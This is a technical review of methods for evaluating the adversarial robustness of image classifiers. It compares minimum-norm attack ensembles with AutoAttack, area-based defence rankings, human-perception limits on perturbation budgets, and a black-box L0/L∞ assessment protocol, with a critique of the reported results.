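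Consider the case of two models that both classify seven unperturbed points correctly. Two of the points lie 1.5 from the first model's boundary and two lie 3.5 from it, while one lies 0.5 from the second model's boundary and two lie 2.5 from it. At a perturbation budget of 1, the first model fails on no points and the second on one. At 2 the failures are two and one, at 3 they are two and three, and at 4 they are four and three. The model with fewer failures therefore changes three times as the budget grows from 1 to 4.

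Training can also tailor a model to the budget used in the test. For two networks trained on images of digits and clothing with an L∞ budget of 0.1, the curve bends at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues think this may be overfitting, meaning that training moved the decision boundary only just past the tested budget, which a score at 0.1 would not reveal.

### Measuring a whole curve

AutoAttack tests one perturbation size per run, so plotting robust accuracy at ten sizes takes ten runs. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run, because it looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each image. *Adversarial Frontiers*, by Scionis and colleagues, combines several such attacks.

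The APGDmin attack is built from Auto-PGD. It treats the model as linear near the image and uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. It then takes Auto-PGD's steps within a budget of that size. If the current image fools the model, the attack shrinks the budget towards the smallest successful perturbation found so far. Otherwise, it enlarges the budget. These adjustments get smaller during the run.

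The full pool contains seven attacks, and three to six of them work under any one norm. Scionis and colleagues restart most of these attacks from five random points and aim them at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. Each run lasts 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. For L∞, running everything would take roughly 60,000 queries per image. The smallest distance any run finds for each image gives what they call the attack frontier.

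To get close to this frontier with fewer queries, they divide a limited number of queries among the attacks with a greedy procedure. It starts with no queries assigned. For every way of raising one attack's share to a higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000, it calculates how much AttackBench's optimality index would improve on average across a set of models, and divides the improvement by the number of extra queries. It makes the change with the highest ratio and repeats until the queries run out or no change helps.

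For example, giving one attack 400 queries might raise the average index by 4 points, or 0.010 per query, while raising another attack's share from 200 to 300 might add 1.5 points, or 0.015 per query. The procedure would add the 100 queries first because they gain more per query, although the 400 would gain more in total. It is quick because Scionis and colleagues had already recorded every attack's best distance after every ten queries and could look up the effect of each change, but it doesn't guarantee the best division of queries.

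They saved the result at tiers of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each tier contains the one below it, so a tester can start with the smallest and continue the same run later. The table shows the division for L∞, including restarts and targeted runs. FMN and PDPGD are existing minimum-norm attacks.

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
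| APGDmin, cross-entropy loss | 800 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| APGDmin, DLR loss | 2,400 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |

### The comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues tested 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. They used 17 models to choose the division of queries and held out the other 13. The average optimality of the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the division works about as well on new models of the same kind as on the models used to choose it.

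The table compares the 12,000-query tier with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. The first results column gives the number of models on which the new ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack over the whole curve, and the second gives the number at the usual budget. The last column shows how much lower the models' robust accuracy was on average under the ensemble than under AutoAttack at the usual budget.

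| Norm | At least as strong over the whole curve | At least as strong at the usual budget | Average advantage at the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The result is clearest under L2. At the usual perturbation budget, the ensemble's 4,000-query tier matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, while AutoAttack used up to 7,006 queries. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 20.3%, which the ensemble lowered to 16.8% with 4,000 queries and 15.5% with 12,000.

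Under L∞, AutoAttack remains slightly better at the usual perturbation budget. Four of the ensemble's five successes there are only ties with AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack never used more than 6,691 queries on these models. The test favours AutoAttack in one respect, because Scionis and colleagues optimised their ensemble for the whole curve, not for that one budget.

The whole-curve comparison relies on interpolation because AutoAttack doesn't return distances. Scionis and colleagues ran the attack at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. This makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is where the true curve lies below the lines, and stronger where it lies above them. Under L∞, the two methods differ by less than 0.3 percentage points of optimality on eight of the 13 models, so interpolation error could account for some of the ten wins.

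### Ranking defences by area

To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues use the area under the robustness curve. They first build an imaginary best model, the defence frontier, by taking the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves on each image. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier's curve:

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\rho_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\rho_{\text{frontier}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon},$$

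where ε_max is the budget at which the frontier's accuracy reaches zero.

The area under each curve equals the average distance over all N images, because an image with a distance of 9 adds 1/N to the curve's height from 0 to 9 and so adds 9/N to the area. In the ten-image example, the average is 8.5 steps for A and 11.5 for B. The frontier uses the larger distance for each image, and its average is 13.7. The index is therefore 62% for A and 84% for B, although A is 30 points more accurate at the usual budget of 8 steps.

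Similar reversals occur among the real models. The table shows five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models under L2, all measured with the 12,000-query tier.

| Model | Trained against | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Rank at 0.5 | DOI | Rank by DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | L2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| C2 | L2 | 73.4% | 2 | 70.4% | 4 |
| C19 | L∞ | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5% | 8 |
| C8 | L1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
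| C9 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4% | 7 |

C8 overtakes eleven models when the ranking uses the area under the curve. C9 trails C19 by 11.4 points at the usual perturbation budget, but its curve falls more slowly and crosses C19's at a larger budget.

The index is relative to the pool of models. Adding a model with larger distances would raise the frontier and lower every other model's percentage. A DOI of 80% in one pool therefore can't be compared with 80% in another, or with 80% under a different norm. The order of the existing models would stay the same, because it depends only on their average distances.

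The attacks matter more because they all need gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensemble doesn't faithfully evaluate models with gradient masking or non-differentiable parts, so the index of such a model would be too high. AutoAttack, by contrast, includes Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients. Every query tier uses gradient attacks, so this concern remains even though the order of the models is identical in all three tiers for six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset.

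Scionis and colleagues suggest a shortcut for comparing a new model with an established one. Extra queries can only lower a measured curve, so if the new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established model's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new model early. This saves two thirds of the queries on the new model, but it assumes that the established model's measured curve is close to its true one. If the established model masks its gradients, the tester may reject the better model.

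### How often the order changes

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by AutoAttack accuracy at ten perturbation budgets. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

These counts seem to conflict with a figure caption in the same paper, which reports only one pair of L∞ curves that cross beyond the usual budget, those of the ImageNet models I1 and I3. Each crossing moves two models by one place, so for ten models to move two places each, there must be at least ten crossings.

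This is partly because the counts cover all ten budgets, including those below the usual one, while the caption refers only to larger budgets. The paper's introduction obscures this difference when it attributes the moves to budgets "beyond the RobustBench reference".

The pair in the caption is probably not the only one whose curves cross. I3 has the highest robust accuracy of the ten at 4/255 but ranks only fourth by area, behind I9, I10 and I4, so each of those three curves must lie above I3's at some budget. At 4/255, I9 is almost level with I3 (54.0% against 54.1%), but its DOI is 83.9% against 75.0%. To gain that much area at smaller budgets alone, I9 would have to lead by more than six points on average between 0 and 4/255, then lose the whole lead by 4/255. I9 more likely pulls ahead beyond 4/255, which would be a second crossing of the kind the caption describes.

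Changes in rank can also exaggerate small differences in robust accuracy. At an L2 budget of 0.5, seven of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies between 62.2% and 66.7%, so a change of 4.5 points can move a model by six places. On 1,000 images, differences of a point or two may be due to chance. C8's rise is too large to be due to chance, and C8 also has a high average distance.

### A limit set by the data

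Accuracy under large perturbations matters only if the perturbed images still show the same thing. Risse and colleagues looked for a limit on perturbation size in the data by measuring how close images of different classes are to each other. Under L∞, the smallest distance between classes is 0.88 for MNIST digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs.

Accuracy and robustness must conflict once the perturbation budget reaches half the smallest distance between images of different classes. They argue that the conflict starts at the full distance. But if two CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 0.27 apart, the image midway between them is within 0.135 of both, and a model can't give it both labels. The limit for CIFAR-10 is therefore about 34/255, well above the usual budget of 8/255. For the traffic signs it is about 9/255, so the usual CIFAR-10 budget would be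 just below the limit.

Even the halved distance may be too large, because it is based only on images in the dataset. For MNIST it would allow budgets up to 0.44, and Risse and colleagues consider 0.3 reasonable. But when other researchers showed people digits altered by 0.3 or 0.4, many no longer saw the original digit.

### Perturbations that change the true class

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for small perturbations that change the class people see in an image without changing the model's answer. They call the resulting images "invariance-based adversarial examples", which are the reverse of the adversarial examples discussed so far.

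Once the perturbation budget is large enough to change an image's true class, a standard robustness test counts wrong answers on that image as correct, because it still uses the original label. For example, if a perturbation within the budget turns a 3 into a 5, a model that still answers "3" passes and a model that recognises the 5 fails.

Replacing a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple takes an L2 perturbation of about 19, and random noise of the same L2 norm is imperceptible. A budget large enough to include that noise also allows the pineapple, and so requires the model to classify the image as a goldfinch even then. A smaller budget avoids this problem but doesn't test the model on the noise.

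A better measure of distance would solve this, but finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the images. If a measure always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify any image by its nearest example.

Tramèr and colleagues created their images from 100 MNIST digits. They searched for similar training digits of other classes, which they could rotate, shift, shear or resize. For L0, they copied over only the groups of pixels needed to change the digit. For L∞, they moved every pixel towards the other digit by at most the budget. One team member also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people gave the digit the same new label.

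| Change | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automatic (about 26 pixels on average when successful) | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The automatic method understates the problem at 0.4, since a person with an image editor succeeded more than twice as often.

They then tested several models on the digits whose labels had changed. The table compares each model's standard robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3 with how often its labels for these digits matched people's labels. ABS and Binary-ABS are two versions of a defence designed for MNIST.

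| Model | Standard robust accuracy | Agreement with people on changed digits |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

The two models with the best standard scores never recognised the new digit. The sample is small, because only a minority of the digits changed class at 0.3, but further tests support the pattern. Tramèr and colleagues trained models at budgets up to 0.4 and found that those trained at larger budgets agreed with people less often. Even models trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

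A model with certified robustness can still disagree with people about altered images. One model came with a proof that it keeps the correct label on at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it concerns the original labels, many of which no longer fit the altered digits.

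Models can learn this behaviour without losing ordinary accuracy because MNIST is so tidy. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in this dataset, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8, and an L∞ change of 0.4 doesn't alter that number much. Training on rotated and shifted digits made models agree with people more often, but those trained at large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended model.

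### What this means for budgets and areas

Perturbation budgets on MNIST are unusually large, and Tramèr and colleagues chose the dataset because it was the only one for which anyone had trained models to withstand such large perturbations. They cite evidence that the problem also arises with photographs. L∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the usual budget, can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, a change of 16/255, about four times the usual budget, can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain.

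Even at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, some perturbed images may no longer fit their labels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network to 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget and showed people images that had fooled it. They estimate that people would reach only about 90% accuracy, because roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their labels. If all of those are among the 26% that the network misclassified, more than a third of its measured failures aren't adversarial examples in the sense used here.

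The study was small, and people also misread some unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so the 10% estimate may be too high. But the error is likely to grow as models improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks produce images that mislead people more easily than those from attacks on ordinary networks. Part of the remaining gap to 100% may therefore result from a flaw in the test.

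The length of a perturbation is also a poor guide to whether people can still recognise a picture. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made very large changes to CIFAR-10 images while keeping one network's answer correct. At an L2 distance of 16, which is 32 times the usual budget, that network was still 100% accurate. A second network, standing in for human viewers, identified 48.5% of the same images, but only about 15% when random noise of equal length replaced the designed changes. A pilot with five people also found a gap between people and the first network, but the pilot was too small to compare the designed changes with random noise.

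These findings matter more for the area under a curve than for a score at 8/255. The area gives equal weight to every budget up to the one at which the last image fails on the most robust model. A single unusually resistant image can set that limit, and the index includes no check that people can still recognise the images at that budget. Kotyan and Vargas avoid such high budgets by testing only at a few low, fixed ones.

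In the ten-image example, B's average distance of 11.5 steps is higher than A's 8.5 because five of B's distances are above 12. If people can reliably recognise the images only up to 12 steps, the tester could measure the area only up to that point. B's area would then fall to 7.1 while A's stayed at 8.5, so A would rank higher. This requires the tester to choose a limit, which the index was meant to avoid, but the tester can justify the limit by showing the altered images to people.

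## An assessment with L0 and L∞ attacks on any classifier

Kotyan and Vargas address the four problems on their list with a fixed set of eight tests. The tester runs two black-box attacks, one under the L0 norm and one under L∞, at four budgets each, and reports the attack success rate on each test for every model. The attacks use only the model's confidence in each class, so they would work on any classifier that outputs confidences, including a neural network, a decision tree or a set of hand-written rules.

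| Part of the protocol | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Black-box attacks that use no gradients | Model dependence |
| One L0 attack and one L∞ attack | Insufficient evaluation and false adversarial samples |
| Four fixed budgets, called robustness levels | Perturbation-dependent results |

The levels are 1, 3, 5 and 10. Under L0, the level is the number of pixels the attack may change. Under L∞, it is how much the attack may change each colour value on the 0–255 scale, so the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 falls between the last two levels. If an attack never succeeds at some level, the model gets a label such as "1-pixel-safe" or "1-threshold-safe".

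### What the attacks search over

The L0 attack, called the few-pixel attack, describes each changed pixel by five numbers: its column, its row, and its new red, green and blue values. It searches over five numbers at level 1 and 50 at level 10. A candidate has room only for the number of pixels the level allows, so it can't exceed the budget. If the search produces a colour value above 255, the attack lowers it to 255. If it produces a column beyond the right edge, the attack continues counting from the left edge.

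The L∞ attack, called the threshold attack, searches over all 3,072 colour values at once and can change each one by any amount up to the budget.

Even the smallest of these searches is too large to complete. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each could take any of 256³ colours, so there are about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. The few-pixel attack tries about 40,000 of them, or two in every million, so its success depends on how well it chooses them.

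### Searching by evolution

The few-pixel attack extends an earlier one. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed a single pixel and used differential evolution to find it. Their search starts with 400 random candidates. In every generation it produces 400 new ones, called children, each from three randomly chosen members of the current population:

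$$\text{child}=a+0.5\,(b-c).$$

(The paper prints a plus sign where this standard formula has a minus.) Suppose a is (10, 20, 200, 50, 50), meaning a pixel in column 10 and row 20 with the colour (200, 50, 50), while b is (14, 22, 180, 90, 50) and c is (10, 16, 220, 70, 50). Half of b minus c is (2, 3, −20, 10, 0). Adding this to a gives the child, a pixel in column 12 and row 23 with the colour (180, 60, 50).

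The attack then runs the model on the picture with the child's pixel in it. It compares each child only with its parent and keeps whichever misleads the model more. This keeps the population varied, because one good candidate can't replace all the others. As the survivors grow more alike, the search takes smaller steps. It ends after 100 generations, or earlier if the model's confidence passes a set limit.

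On three CIFAR-10 networks, the search needed an average of 12,400 to 20,000 model queries per image. Su and colleagues also compared it with random search, giving each method 80,000 queries.

| Network | Success with differential evolution | Success with random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Network in Network (NIN) | 72.9% | 41.7% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% |

VGG16's weak pixels are harder to find, so a tester who only tried random pixels would wrongly think it much more robust than the other two networks. The success rates are high partly because the images came from the Kaggle contest version of CIFAR-10, which includes blurred, rotated and noisy pictures. Su and colleagues also counted pictures that the networks misclassified before the attack. On the original test set, with only correctly classified pictures, one-pixel attacks succeeded 23% to 35% of the time.

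Kotyan and Vargas tried differential evolution for both attacks but settled on the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). CMA-ES keeps a normal distribution over candidates instead of a population. In each generation, it draws candidates from the distribution and ranks them by how far they lower the model's confidence in the correct class. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the better candidates and stretches it along the directions that helped.

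They allow up to 40,000 evaluations for each few-pixel attack and 39,200 for each threshold attack. If no search stops early, the eight tests take about 317,000 evaluations per image, or 32 million for 100 images, far more than AutoAttack needs. Attacking without gradients takes many evaluations, which is one reason for testing at four levels rather than measuring a whole robustness curve.

### Results for ten models

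Kotyan and Vargas attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images on each of seven networks and three defences. Six of the networks are convolutional, ranging from the small LeNet of 1998 to WideResNet. The seventh, CapsNet, has a different architecture that routes the outputs of groups of neurons differently for each image.

The defences are adversarial training, total variance minimisation (TVM) and feature squeezing. TVM removes a few pixels and reconstructs a smoother picture, while feature squeezing reduces the number of colours or blurs the picture. The table gives attack success rates in percent, so lower numbers mean a more robust model.

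| Model | Ordinary accuracy | L0, level 1 | L0, 3 | L0, 5 | L0, 10 | L∞, level 1 | L∞, 3 | L∞, 5 | L∞, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 95.1 | 11 | 55 | 75 | 94 | 15 | 97 | 98 | 100 |
| DenseNet | 94.5 | 9 | 43 | 66 | 78 | 23 | 68 | 72 | 74 |
| ResNet | 92.7 | 12 | 52 | 73 | 85 | 33 | 71 | 76 | 83 |
| NIN | 90.9 | 18 | 62 | 81 | 90 | 11 | 86 | 88 | 92 |
| AllConv | 88.5 | 11 | 31 | 57 | 77 | 9 | 70 | 73 | 75 |
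| CapsNet | 79.0 | 21 | 37 | 49 | 57 | 13 | 34 | 72 | 97 |
| LeNet | 73.6 | 58 | 86 | 94 | 99 | 44 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial training | 87.1 | 22 | 52 | 66 | 86 | 3 | 12 | 25 | 57 |
| TVM | 47.6 | 16 | 12 | 20 | 24 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Feature squeezing | 92.4 | 17 | 49 | 69 | 78 | 26 | 63 | 66 | 74 |

No model earned any of the "safe" labels. The adversarially trained network came closest, with three failures in 100 at L∞ level 1.

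Adversarial training is the clearest argument for testing with both norms. It cut the success rate of L∞ attacks on the ResNet from 71% to 12% at level 3 and from 83% to 57% at level 10. It didn't help against L0 attacks, whose success rate stayed at 52% at level 3 and went from 85% to 86% at level 10. Kotyan and Vargas attribute the lack of improvement to the training images, which came from PGD attacks under L∞.

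The comparison isn't strictly controlled. Vargas and Kotyan (2019) say in *Robustness Assessment for Adversarial Machine Learning*, the preprint of the study, that they downloaded the adversarially trained network, so it may differ from their ResNet in more than the defence. But Tramèr and Boneh got the same result when they trained networks against one norm and attacked them under another. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) also warns that networks vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa.

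At level 10, CapsNet was the most robust of the seven networks under L0, where 57% of attacks succeeded, but only the fifth most robust under L∞, where 97% did. At level 3, however, it was easily the most robust under L∞, with 34% of attacks succeeding, compared with 68% for the next best network. The choice between these levels would therefore decide whether a tester recommended CapsNet against L∞ attacks.

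TVM looks far more robust than everything else because the success rate leaves out images that a model gets wrong without any attack. The best network that Kotyan and Vargas could train with TVM on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of only 47.6% before any attack. Multiplying that by the share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack gives a robust accuracy at level 10 of 36% under L0 and 41% under L∞. These are only slightly above CapsNet's 34% under L0 and the adversarially trained network's 37% under L∞.

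### Images that only one attack breaks

On ResNet at level 10, the few-pixel attack succeeded on 85% of the 100 images and the threshold attack on 83%, but Kotyan and Vargas found that about 17% of the images were vulnerable to only one of the two. This implies that both attacks succeeded on about 75 images, only the few-pixel attack on about ten, and only the threshold attack on about eight. With either attack alone, 15 or 17 images would seem robust at this level, but only about seven withstood both.

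Some of this disagreement may come from chance rather than the norms, because both searches are random. A second run of the few-pixel attack would probably also break a few images that the first run missed. The study doesn't report how often two runs of the same attack disagree, so we can't tell how much of the 17% is due to the norm. The results for adversarial training and CapsNet don't have this problem, because the gaps are much larger.

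Kotyan and Vargas want few but sufficient tests, and they show that one norm isn't sufficient. They didn't try adding an L1 or L2 attack, which would have to break hardly any new images to show that two norms are enough.

### Areas under the curves

To check whether four levels are enough, Kotyan and Vargas also ran both attacks at budgets up to 127 pixels or steps and calculated the area under each network's curve. They treat a larger area as better, so the curves must count the images on which the attack fails. As with the index of Scionis and colleagues, dividing the area by the number of images then gives the average size of the smallest successful perturbation.

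| Network | Average under L0, in pixels | Average under L∞, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| DenseNet | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| ResNet | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| NIN | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| AllConv | 11.2 | 8.5 |
| CapsNet | 24.9 | 4.0 |
| LeNet | 1.4 | 1.0 |

CapsNet ranks first under L0 and AllConv under L∞. Kotyan and Vargas pick out the same two networks from the four levels, so they conclude that the levels approximate the curves well with little computation.

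CapsNet's large L0 average comes mostly from twelve images that the few-pixel attack couldn't break even by changing 127 pixels. Those twelve account for about 1,524 of its total area of 2,493. The other 88 images average 11 pixels, about the same as AllConv. Kotyan and Vargas warn that trying to break every image can favour models that place a few images far from the decision boundary.

It's also possible that the twelve images aren't robust at all. It would be remarkable if a network gave the right answer however an eighth of the pixels were changed. To change 127 pixels, the attack has to choose 635 numbers, and it may have failed to find a combination that works.

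### Reusing adversarial examples

A full assessment is slow, so Kotyan and Vargas tested a shortcut. They saved the adversarial examples found on each model and tried them on all the other models. Testing a new model with these saved examples takes one query per image instead of tens of thousands.

Most of the differences between L0 and L∞ disappeared in this test. The L0 examples transferred somewhat less well, which suggests that the right pixel to change varies more from model to model than the right faint pattern does. Kotyan and Vargas add that the results are only a lower bound on the real success rates, and not a close one.

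They also say that the shortcut measures whether adversarial examples exist, regardless of how hard they are to find. That is true of the search on the target, but the result now depends on the surrogate. The saved images also came from attacks at different budgets, mostly 1 to 10 but up to 127. Images from a model that is hard to attack have larger perturbations, which are likely to fool more of the other models. The transfer test therefore mixes budgets, which the robustness levels are meant to prevent.

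### The argument against L1 and L2

Kotyan and Vargas leave out L1 and L2 because these norms don't restrict how the change is spread over the image. For example, an L1 size of 765 could be one black pixel turned white or 765 colour values each changed by one. L0 and L∞ do restrict the spread, so Kotyan and Vargas infer that a low limit on either prevents unrecognisable pictures.

Their counter-example is the unrecognisable picture at an L2 distance of 356 from its original. Spread evenly over the picture, that change would be only 6.4 steps per colour value, much too faint to hide most objects, so it must be concentrated in part of the picture. Suppose a small aeroplane covers 50 pixels and is 29 steps darker than the sky behind it. Painting over it with sky is a change of L2 length 355 and leaves nothing to recognise. Neither of the protocol's attacks could do this at level 10, because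 it changes more than ten pixels, each by more than ten steps.

The counter-example holds even though the paper gives the largest L2 length of a one-pixel change as 765 instead of 442, because 356 is below both. But the L2 length can't make the picture false, because the protocol's own attacks allow greater lengths.

| Level | Largest L2 length of a few-pixel change | Largest L2 length of a threshold change |
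|---|---|---|
| 1 | 442 | 55 |
| 3 | 765 | 166 |
| 5 | 988 | 277 |
| 10 | 1,397 | 554 |

The attacks reach such lengths in practice. In the preprint, Vargas and Kotyan report that threshold attacks at level 10 had average L2 lengths of 400 to 443, depending on the model. (The published averages are much smaller, about 65 to 185, apparently because the later version counts each image at the lowest budget at which an attack succeeded.) So a perturbation with an L2 length of 443 may leave a picture looking almost untouched, while a shorter one of 356 may make it unrecognisable. This supports the view that L2 is a poor measure of whether a picture is still recognisable.

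L0 and L∞ aren't necessarily good measures of whether an attack preserves what a picture shows. At level 10, the L0 limit leaves at least 1,014 of the 1,024 pixels unchanged, and the L∞ limit keeps every colour value within ten steps of the original. Neither limit ensures that the picture still shows the same object. If the aeroplane is only ten steps darker than the sky, the threshold attack can erase it, and if it covers only ten pixels, the few-pixel attack can. The threshold attack's change has an L2 length of 122, so the usual L2 budget of 127.5 steps would also allow it.

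Other papers reject all these norms as measures of what people see. According to *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), closeness under a norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that removing a few important edges can change what people see while the norm stays small, and that a slight rotation, which people barely notice, produces a large norm.

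To support their claim, Kotyan and Vargas would need to show the attacked images to people, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they found digits that changed class after edits to about 26 pixels. Low limits probably keep most CIFAR-10 photographs recognisable. But Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fitted their labels at 8 steps, so people may still need to inspect images attacked at level 10.

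### How much the search misses

Before choosing CMA-ES, Kotyan and Vargas ran both search methods on ResNet and CapsNet. The table gives the success rates of the threshold attack.

| Network | Search method | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Differential evolution | 5% | 23% | 53% | 82% |
| ResNet | CMA-ES | 33% | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| CapsNet | Differential evolution | 11% | 13% | 15% | 23% |
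| CapsNet | CMA-ES | 13% | 34% | 72% | 97% |

At level 10, differential evolution has a success rate of 23% against CapsNet and 82% against ResNet, which makes CapsNet look far more robust. CMA-ES reverses the order, with 97% against CapsNet and 83% against ResNet. Both tests use the same images, norm and budget, and neither method uses gradients. A model-agnostic attack can therefore run on any classifier and still be much better at finding adversarial examples for some classifiers than for others.

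Differential evolution did worse than CMA-ES despite having nearly eight times as many evaluations, about 307,000 from 3,072 candidates in each of 100 generations. Kotyan and Vargas suggest that some of its variables settled too early. They used a basic version of the method. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) points out that the one-pixel attack had also been tested with only one simple version, leaving open how others would compare.

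CMA-ES may not be close to the best possible search either. Its matrix describing how 3,072 variables should change together has about 4.7 million separate entries, and 39,200 evaluations are too few to estimate most of them. A third method could change the order of the models again.

The few-pixel results are direct evidence that the attack missed adversarial examples. On TVM, its success rate fell from 16% at level 1 to 12% at level 3. An attacker who may change three pixels can always make the successful one-pixel change and leave the other two alone, so a complete search would never do worse with a larger budget. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to check for such decreases, because they probably mean the attack is flawed.

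The likely reason here is that the attack must choose 15 numbers instead of five with the same 40,000 evaluations. TVM may also make the search harder if it picks the pixels to remove at random, because the classifier's confidence then changes from query to query. A tester can correct the drop by counting every image broken at a lower level as broken at the higher levels too, which would raise TVM's level 3 figure to at least 16%. The corrected figure would still leave out any examples that the search missed at every level.

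One table in the published paper probably has two rows of few-pixel results for CapsNet swapped. It lists success rates of 21%, 37%, 49% and 57% under differential evolution, but another table lists the same rates under CMA-ES. The preprint lists them under CMA-ES in both places, which also fits the statement in the text that each method won the same number of few-pixel comparisons.

### The comparison with gradient attacks

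Kotyan and Vargas also ran five gradient attacks and concluded that the threshold attack is more accurate and needs smaller perturbations. On ResNet, PGD with a budget of 8 steps succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 83% for the threshold attack at level 10.

The larger budget can't explain most of that gap. PGD at 8 steps normally leaves an undefended network with almost no accuracy, and Boytsov and colleagues measured 0% for their ResNet-18. The warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list include a black-box attack that beats a white-box one and a many-step attack that fails to beat a single-step one. Here the single-step attack succeeded on ResNet 52% of the time, almost as often as 20-step PGD.

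The gradients may have been nearly useless because the network was so confident, or the attack software may have used poor settings. Either way, the threshold attack found many adversarial examples that these runs of PGD missed, but the comparison does not show that it is stronger than a well-run gradient attack.

### How small are the perturbations?

The abstracts of both versions say that the threshold attack needs only 12% of the one-pixel attack's perturbation to achieve similar results. The published L2 averages don't support that figure. At level 1, the threshold attack's perturbation averages about 39 on every network and the few-pixel attack's averages between 172 and 192, a ratio of 20% to 23%.

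The claim probably dates from the preprint, where Vargas and Kotyan report one-pixel averages of 248 to 308. These averages give ratios of 13% to 16%, with the lowest for CapsNet. The 12% figure seems to have stayed in the text when the measurements changed.

The two attacks don't always give similar results. At level 1 in the published comparison, the threshold attack succeeded on 43% of ResNet's images and the one-pixel attack on 29%. On CapsNet, the threshold attack succeeded on only 13% of images and the one-pixel attack on 29%.

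The comparison also depends on the norm. At level 1, no colour value changes by more than one step, so the sum of the absolute changes is at least as large as the sum of their squares. An L2 norm of 39.2 therefore implies an L1 norm of at least 1,537, while a one-pixel change has an L1 norm of at most 765. The threshold attack's perturbation is about a fifth the size of the one-pixel attack's under L2, but more than twice the size under L1.

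### One hundred images, one dataset and no rotations

With 100 images, a success rate of 85% has a margin of error of about seven points, and a rate of 50% has a margin of about ten. The 26-point drop that adversarial training produced under L∞ is much too large to be chance. CapsNet's 20-point lead over AllConv under L0 at level 10 is probably too large as well. But Kotyan and Vargas treat results more than five points apart as different when they count how often each network comes out near the top, and a gap of six or seven points could easily be chance.

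They repeated the attacks on different images for the comparison with gradient attacks, and warned that the success rates may differ slightly. At level 10 the rates differed by at most six percentage points, but at level 1, one-pixel success rose on all seven networks, by ten points on average. ResNet's rate rose from 12% to 29%, which moved it from one of the most robust networks under this test to one of the least. Independent chance variation is unlikely to explain increases on all seven networks. The second set of images may have been easier to attack, or something in the procedure may have changed.

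This matters for the labels, which require a success rate of exactly zero. If an attack failed on all 100 test images, its true success rate could still be about 3%. The search is also known to miss adversarial examples, so "1-pixel-safe" would mean only that one attack had failed on 100 images.

All the tests used CIFAR-10, and an order found on one set of images may not hold on another. In the one-pixel study, Su and colleagues found VGG16 the most robust of their three networks on the Kaggle images, but AllConv the most robust on the original test set. (They had also modified AllConv slightly between the two tests.)

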